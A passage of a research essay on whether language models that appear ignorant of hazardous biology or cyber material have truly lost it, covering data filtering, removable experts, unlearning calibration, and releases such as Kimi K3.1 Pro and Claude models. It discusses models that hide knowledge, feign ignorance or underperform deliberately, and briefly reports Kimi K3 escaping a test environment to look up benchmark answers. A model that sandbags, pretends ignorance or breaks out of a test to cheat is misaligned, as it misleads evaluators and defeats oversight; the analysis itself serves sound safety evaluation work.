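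Evaluators can avoid much of this by reporting the accuracy of the model's most likely answer separately from its confidence, and by treating a gap between them as a finding. If accuracy on hazardous questions is well above confidence, Rabanser and colleagues' alarm is a sign that the model still has the knowledge. This comparison won't catch a model that also gives wrong answers, as the password-locked and circuit-broken models in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* did, with low confidence. An evaluator who took low confidence for ignorance would have cleared both models, although detectors that read only their outputs could usually tell hidden answers from real gaps in knowledge.

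## Experiments that remove the knowledge itself

If a model has no knowledge of a subject, its low confidence is accurate and its "I don't know" is true. Removing hazardous knowledge might therefore avoid the problems of hiding it. Developers can try this by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, or by concentrating the knowledge in parts of the model they can later delete.

### Filtering the training data

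O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. To filter the data, a keyword search first flags documents that contain at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. A small classifier then decides which flagged documents to discard. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, a little over 8% of the main training documents.

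The unfiltered model answered 52.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and two filtered models answered 39.9% and 41.2%. The filtered models may still know very little of the material despite scoring well above the 25% expected from guessing, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models about 34%. O'Brien and colleagues also had the models score each answer separately, so that they couldn't compare options, and the most strictly filtered model dropped to 24.4%.

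On the full test, a model of this size that lacks the knowledge should therefore answer roughly 40% of the questions correctly, with about 40% confidence. A model that scores 25%, which many unlearning papers treat as the ideal, may also have lost the ability to use clues in the wording. A weakness of the experiment is that the unfiltered model didn't know much either, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out.

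O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the filtered data to make the knowledge harder to restore. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test. The result is another reason to doubt counterfactual tuning, which relies on similar material.

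A document filter has to discard a whole article to remove one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marks the medical tokens, and training ignores the model's predictions of them. In one version, a placeholder also replaces the tokens in the text. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th.

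### Moving knowledge into removable parts

Filters miss some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. During training, text labeled as biology can change only this part, which they set to zero afterwards. Biology text that the labels missed also tends to change mostly this part, so labeling errors do less harm than they would with a filter.

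Their way of measuring the result would be useful in unlearning research generally. After the deletion, a model may give biology words a very low probability everywhere, which raises its loss even if it still knows which word is right. Before measuring the loss, Shilov and colleagues therefore fit a correction bᵢ to the score zᵢ of each token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

The correction for a token is the same in every context, so it can make biology words more likely overall but can't determine which one belongs in a particular sentence. Any loss that remains after the correction is therefore better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than the uncorrected loss is.

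Both filtering and this method require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt the second idea to finished models. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it:

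y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's internal state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. The Qwen3.5 model they used has 256 of these experts in each of 40 layers and chooses eight at a time. REX has three steps:

1. Count how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals by scaling them down.
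2. Train the experts and the router on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text can change only the copies and general text only the originals. Extra losses push the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and general tokens elsewhere.
3. Delete the copies, then apply a light round of RMU to the experts that remain.

The table gives the biology results for Qwen3.5 as percentages. The last column shows scores after training on another 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material.

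| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 | – |
| REX | 32.4 | 77.2 | 42.8 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 28.1 | – |

Gradient ascent produces the lowest biology score, but the model's MMLU score is also close to guessing, so the model has lost nearly all its knowledge. REX suppresses more biology knowledge than RMU does and lowers general knowledge by about five points.

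This method removes less knowledge than its name suggests. Deleting the copies lowers the biology score by about 20 points, and the round of RMU lowers it by another 30. Most of the drop therefore comes from RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states. Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoder results suggest that this scrambling can leave knowledge in place.

The results of further training support this reading. The score of 42.8% applies when the developer puts the copies back, trains the whole model and deletes them again. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, and when Jin and colleagues trained that model without them, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before RMU. Ordinary training on unrelated material seems to have undone the scrambling and left only the effect of the deletion.

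The effect of the deletion is specific to the copies. In Intern-S2, another model, deleting them lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. Jin and colleagues also found that putting the copies back into the finished Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the copies hold the knowledge. But RMU had changed only a few early layers, so the copies may also carry hazardous text past those layers intact, allowing later layers to use the knowledge they still contain.

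*Safin-1.5* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies REX to biology and cybersecurity together, with one set of 16 removable experts per layer.

### Confident without knowledge

A model can be overconfident about a subject it knows nothing about. Shukla and Modi also tested Llama-3.1-8B before it had learned anything about TOFU's fictional authors. It answered 26.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, but its ECE was 0.519.

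If the model was overconfident in every confidence group, the ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence was 0.263 + 0.519, or about 78%. The Brier score of 1.149 fits this estimate, since a model that put 78% on its chosen option every time and split the rest evenly would score about 1.11 on Shukla and Modi's scale.

The model's F1 score was 0.141, and a model that always chose the same letter would score about 0.10 if the measure averages over the four letters. Much of the model's confidence may therefore have come from a preference for one letter, which Gu and colleagues also found after NPO, and it probably didn't hold false beliefs about the authors. A monitor that checks the probability of the chosen option would still pass most of these guesses.

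Other models that lack the same knowledge can be much better calibrated. Shukla and Modi's retrained models had an ECE of 0.083 on the authors left out of their training when the forget set was 10% of the authors, and 0.067 when it was 5%. At 1% the ECE was 0.212, but that forget set has only 40 questions. Training on the same kind of question about other authors had apparently brought the models' confidence close to their accuracy.

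Whether unlearning seems to help or hurt calibration can therefore depend on the comparison model. On the forgotten 10%, the four unlearned models had ECEs from 0.046 to 0.245. All four were better calibrated than the model with no TOFU training, whose ECE on those authors was 0.497, but three were worse calibrated than the retrained model. The retrained model is the fairer comparison, as it was for the retained authors.

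### How much invention is normal?

Confabulation should also be compared with that of a model that never learned the material. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, TOFU's reference model hallucinated on 74% of questions about authors it had never seen. If a suppressed model invented answers to 80% of those questions, suppression would account for only about six percentage points. The original model is a poor baseline because it knows the answers and is therefore less likely to invent them. Zero is still a sensible target for a product, since a false answer misleads the user whatever caused it, but using zero as the baseline exaggerates the harm done by suppression.

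For hazardous biology, the right comparison would be a filtered model with the same chat training as the suppressed one. Gu and colleagues found that an RMU model almost never admits ignorance, but this is hard to interpret without that comparison, because a model that had never read about viruses might admit it just as rarely. O'Brien and colleagues' models can't settle this directly because they had no separate chat training, so there is little reason to expect them to decline to answer.

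Rathi and Radford come closest to this comparison. They gave their models chat training and asked them common health questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged answers from the token-filtered models correct ten to twenty times less often than those from the unfiltered model. The filtered models still answered despite lacking the knowledge. Some answers repeated themselves or had nothing to do with the question, and others were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips.

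Training with placeholders made refusal easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary instructions, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary instructions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

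A token-filtered model may learn to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Probes on filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. So the filtered models probably refuse because the subject is unfamiliar, not because they estimate that they don't know the particular answer. A model that lacks the knowledge usually can't answer questions on unfamiliar subjects anyway, so its trained "I don't know" is mostly true.

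No one seems to have published measurements of calibration in filtered models, or of how often these models abstain without being trained to refuse. Jin and colleagues also evaluate REX only by accuracy. The gap would be fairly easy to fill, because O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models, and anyone could compare their confidence on the same multiple-choice questions.

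### What removal costs

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering added at most 0.83% to the computing needed for training. But filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who recognizes a new hazard later has to train the model again. Training one of the models in their study took about five days on 128 specialized processors. REX needs far less training. *Safin-1.5* used about 67 million tokens to move the knowledge, compared with the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model.

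All these methods weaken useful knowledge of related subjects. Shilov and colleagues measured this loss in a small model trained on Wikipedia by calculating how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The figure was 7% when they filtered out only biology articles and 67% when they also filtered out those three subjects. It was 38% for their own method, which suppressed biology more than either filter.

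REX has a similar side effect. On Intern-S2, accuracy on the biology and health parts of MMLU was 68.2% after REX, compared with 85.8% when Jin and colleagues applied the same round of RMU to the original model. On all other subjects, the two models were within a percentage point of each other. A medical student would notice the loss, which could also leave the model overconfident in biology and health.

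Filtering is much harder to reverse than unlearning. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, an RMU model returned to the unfiltered model's level after training on 13 million tokens of biology, while the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. Filtered models did well when they had the passage. A filtered model's low confidence can therefore be accurate when the model answers from memory but a poor guide to what it could do with a search engine, so evaluators need to test it both ways.

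Circuit-breaking did prevent models from using the passage. That is safer against misuse, but the model then fails on a question even when the passage contains the answer. No combination of defenses held when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model on hazardous text and supplied the passage. They also suggest that a company could make use of a model's ability to draw on supplied text. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it could give trusted researchers a version connected to a database of sensitive biology and leave the database out for everyone else.

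## What released models and developers' rules show

The experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, but a commercial model goes through many kinds of training, and its developer decides how much of that to publish. To prevent misuse, the developer may leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, add a separate filter, or lower the model's confidence on a subject. Only the last is confidence suppression, and a low score on a test of hacking or biology isn't enough to tell which method the developer used.

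### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the earlier model further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public version but kept general programming tasks.

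Moonshot then compared the public version with one trained without the removal. In each task, the model received a program such as the Linux kernel, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual defenses switched on. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the public version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores on this test for Kimi K3 and an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

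| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages match whole numbers out of 21, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, removing the data changed the result by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. The real effect could also be larger than the difference in scores, because a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A model whose chance of solving a task falls from 90% to 60% per attempt will still solve it within three independent attempts 94% of the time.

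In either case, the removal undid little of the gain from further training. The public version scored 48 points above Kimi K3, compared with 57 points for the version without the removal.

By Moonshot's account, the company removed training data and didn't train the model to be less confident. This gave the model less practice, but it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, never saw the filtered material. A model with less practice might hesitate over an attack, or it might write one that fails and present it with complete confidence.

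Moonshot also stated a rule that its open models shouldn't extend the frontier of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It argues that open access also helps defenders, such as teams that check old code for flaws. Maier takes this argument seriously but points out that the comparison with closed models depends on an internal test. The rule's limit also depends on closed models, so it will permit more cyberattack ability whenever they improve.

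### Claude models

Anthropic came closest to announcing a targeted reduction with Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company's statement about the model's cybersecurity abilities: "During its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The company doesn't name a method or claim success in that sentence. The efforts could have involved data removal, unlearning or something else, so it would be wrong to call them confidence suppression.

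In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's evaluations as showing that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 overall but about as good at cybersecurity. A successful attempt to reduce the model's cybersecurity ability would produce this pattern, but so would training that happened to help more with other subjects.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a simpler measure, which was to deliberately avoid training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks because it was more capable in general. It was nearly as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model for security work, but far worse at turning them into working attacks. Practice may matter more for building attacks than for finding flaws. The comparison can't establish this because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, whereas Moonshot compared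 two versions of the same one.

The gap closed within months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published with the model, reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Much of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

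Anthropic relies on filters outside the model most openly in Fable and Mythos. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 responds instead on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the newer pair also share one model and differ in their safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

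A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't change the model's confidence. It could still cause errors in an uncertainty monitor. If a company sets a confidence threshold by testing Fable 5, and the filter then passes a question to Opus 4.8, the monitor would apply Fable 5's threshold to Opus 4.8's answer. Recording which model produced each answer would solve the problem.

### Tests of honesty after the changes

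Moonshot reports that 8.3% of K3.1 Pro's claims were false on an internal test with deliberately difficult prompts, compared with 23.4% of Kimi K3's. But K3.1 Pro also had much more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the security data. To measure that effect, Moonshot could run the same test, with security questions included, on the version that scored 90.5% for hacking.

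The share of false claims doesn't measure calibration either. It can fall because a model makes fewer doubtful claims, even if its confidence in the remaining false ones is unchanged.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports broader testing, with separate evaluations for factual hallucinations, overconfidence and lying. The lying evaluation uses Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more. This can happen if a model answers more questions. For example, a hypothetical older model might get 50 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 30. A newer one that gets 60 right, gets 23 wrong and declines 17 is more accurate but also makes more false statements.

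Leaving out cyber tasks can't easily explain this difference, because Anthropic left them out for both models.

Anthropic also found what it calls a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If a model tends to sound sure when it isn't, lowering its internal confidence on hazardous content may not make its answers there more hesitant. Anthropic doesn't draw this inference, but Miao and Ungar's finding that stated confidence and accuracy follow largely separate internal directions also supports it.

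### What outsiders can and can't check

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in early November. Anyone with enough hardware can now read the model's output probabilities and internal states. The hardware is a serious obstacle because a model with about three trillion weights takes up roughly three terabytes at one byte per weight.

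Kimi K3 is also open, so researchers could measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in both models, on security questions and on other programming questions. The extra reinforcement learning should affect both subjects, so if the gap changed much more on security questions, removing the security data would be a likely reason. A version trained the same way but with the security data left in would allow a better comparison, but the purpose of removing the data was to avoid releasing that version.

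Outsiders can also check the hacking scores. CAISI, the AI testing center at the US standards agency NIST, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on the ExploitBench test, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the open model most capable of cyberattacks as of June 2026. ExploitBench records how far a model gets through the stages of an attack, so running it on K3.1 Pro could show whether the missing practice matters more for the early stages or the late ones. No one can tell this from Moonshot's scores, which record only pass or fail.

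Independent testers would also need to watch for cheating. Moonshot's test uses flaws that were already public, and Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Outsiders can learn less about Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. Anthropic can tell inability from refusal by testing a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards. In a test of whether Opus 5 could run a political influence operation by itself, the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, and the finished model refused. Someone with access only to the finished model would have seen the refusal without learning whether the model could do the task.

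Even a helpful-only version of a model could mislead an evaluator if the developer had used confidence suppression, because removing the safeguards wouldn't undo an earlier change to the weights. The model would then comply with requests but answer them badly, and the evaluator might conclude that it had never learned the material.

### Does a suppressed model deceive anyone?

Anthropic trains its models towards values set out in a document called Claude's constitution, and reports that Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to it. A general score can't show whether confidence suppression is honest, because suppression can follow one rule of honesty while breaking another. It seems reasonable that a model that has to withhold hazardous information should decline openly, not pretend to be ignorant, and not pass off a deliberately weak answer as its best effort.

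Confidence suppression is a poor way to get a model to decline openly. Most of the unlearned models that Gu and colleagues tested hardly ever declined, and a model that replies "I don't know" hides the real reason, which is that its developer doesn't want it to answer. A developer who uses suppression could also train the model to reply that it won't help with the subject and that its answers there are unreliable by design. That reply would be true whether or not the suppression had worked.

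A model breaks the rule against deliberately weak answers if it chooses to underperform. With a suppressed model, the developer made that choice during training, so the model may be keeping the rule while the developer uses the model to mislead people. Disclosure largely answers this objection. Moonshot published the effect of its data removal, and Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 would answer some of Fable 5's questions. A general announcement still doesn't tell users which answers are weaker.

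Pretended ignorance is the hardest case. One can defend suppression by arguing that speakers are honest when what they say matches their state at that moment. Someone who has forgotten a password tells the truth by saying so, even if they took a drug to forget it. Confidence suppression changes the model, and the changed model reports its changed state, so it isn't lying by Ren and colleagues' definition.

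This defense works only if training changed the model's knowledge, not just its reports of that knowledge. Gu and colleagues trained a model to respond "I don't know", but it still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly, which suggests that training left much of its knowledge intact.

A defender could reply that "I don't know" often means only "I can't recall it". People with a name on the tip of their tongue honestly say they can't remember it, though they would recognize it in a list. A model might likewise recognize a fact it can't produce. But if asked, those people would also say that they would recognize the name.

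Researchers could test this by asking a suppressed model an open question and, when it claims ignorance, asking how likely it would be to pick the right answer from four options. If it said 25% but then got 70% right across many such questions, its claims about itself would be false even on the generous reading of "know". If it predicted about 70%, there would be much less reason to think it was pretending.

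On present evidence, the defense holds for a model like Sun and colleagues', which really was guessing on multiple-choice questions, but not for models that have learned to deny knowledge they can still use. Models trained with RMU fall in between, because they do little better than guessing but decoders can recover some of the facts from their internal states.

Even a sincere "I don't know" from a model can mislead an evaluator, because someone else may still be able to extract the information. A developer who presents such answers as evidence of safety without disclosing the suppression is misleading the evaluator, whether or not the answers are sincere.

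### Politically censored models

Models that withhold politically sensitive facts may offer a natural experiment, because their developers want to block certain answers, not make the model worse in general. NIST reports that when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rates in Chinese were similar to those of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

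If the model gives a fact in English but withholds it in Chinese, the fact is in its weights, and a claim of ignorance in Chinese would be false. This is another form of masked knowledge, which a user can expose by switching languages. A single-language evaluation could likewise miss hazardous knowledge.

The difference between languages doesn't prove that Moonshot trained the model to deny anything. Much of the Chinese text available for training has been censored, so a model could learn to avoid these subjects in Chinese by imitation. A censorship rate also combines open refusals, false denials and repetitions of the official account. These differ a good deal in honesty, so researchers would have to count them separately.

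Safety training is meant to keep dangerous methods from people who might use them, and a model can do this by refusing openly, without asserting anything false about the world. Political censorship hides facts that are often well documented elsewhere, and denying that an event took place is itself a false claim. Censorship might also damage related answers more than safety training does, because a consistent denial requires changing the story of what came before and after the event. Ye and colleagues' results on training with false facts make this plausible, but comparing a model's Chinese and English answers can't test it, because the same training shaped both.

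Researchers could still use the same models to study a narrower question about confidence. They could ask an open model the same multiple-choice questions about censored and uncensored events in Chinese and English, and compare the probability it gives the right option with its accuracy. If the right option were still the most likely in Chinese but had a much lower probability, the model would be underconfident in a way that resembles confidence suppression. If a false option became the most likely and had a high probability, the result would look more like counterfactual tuning.
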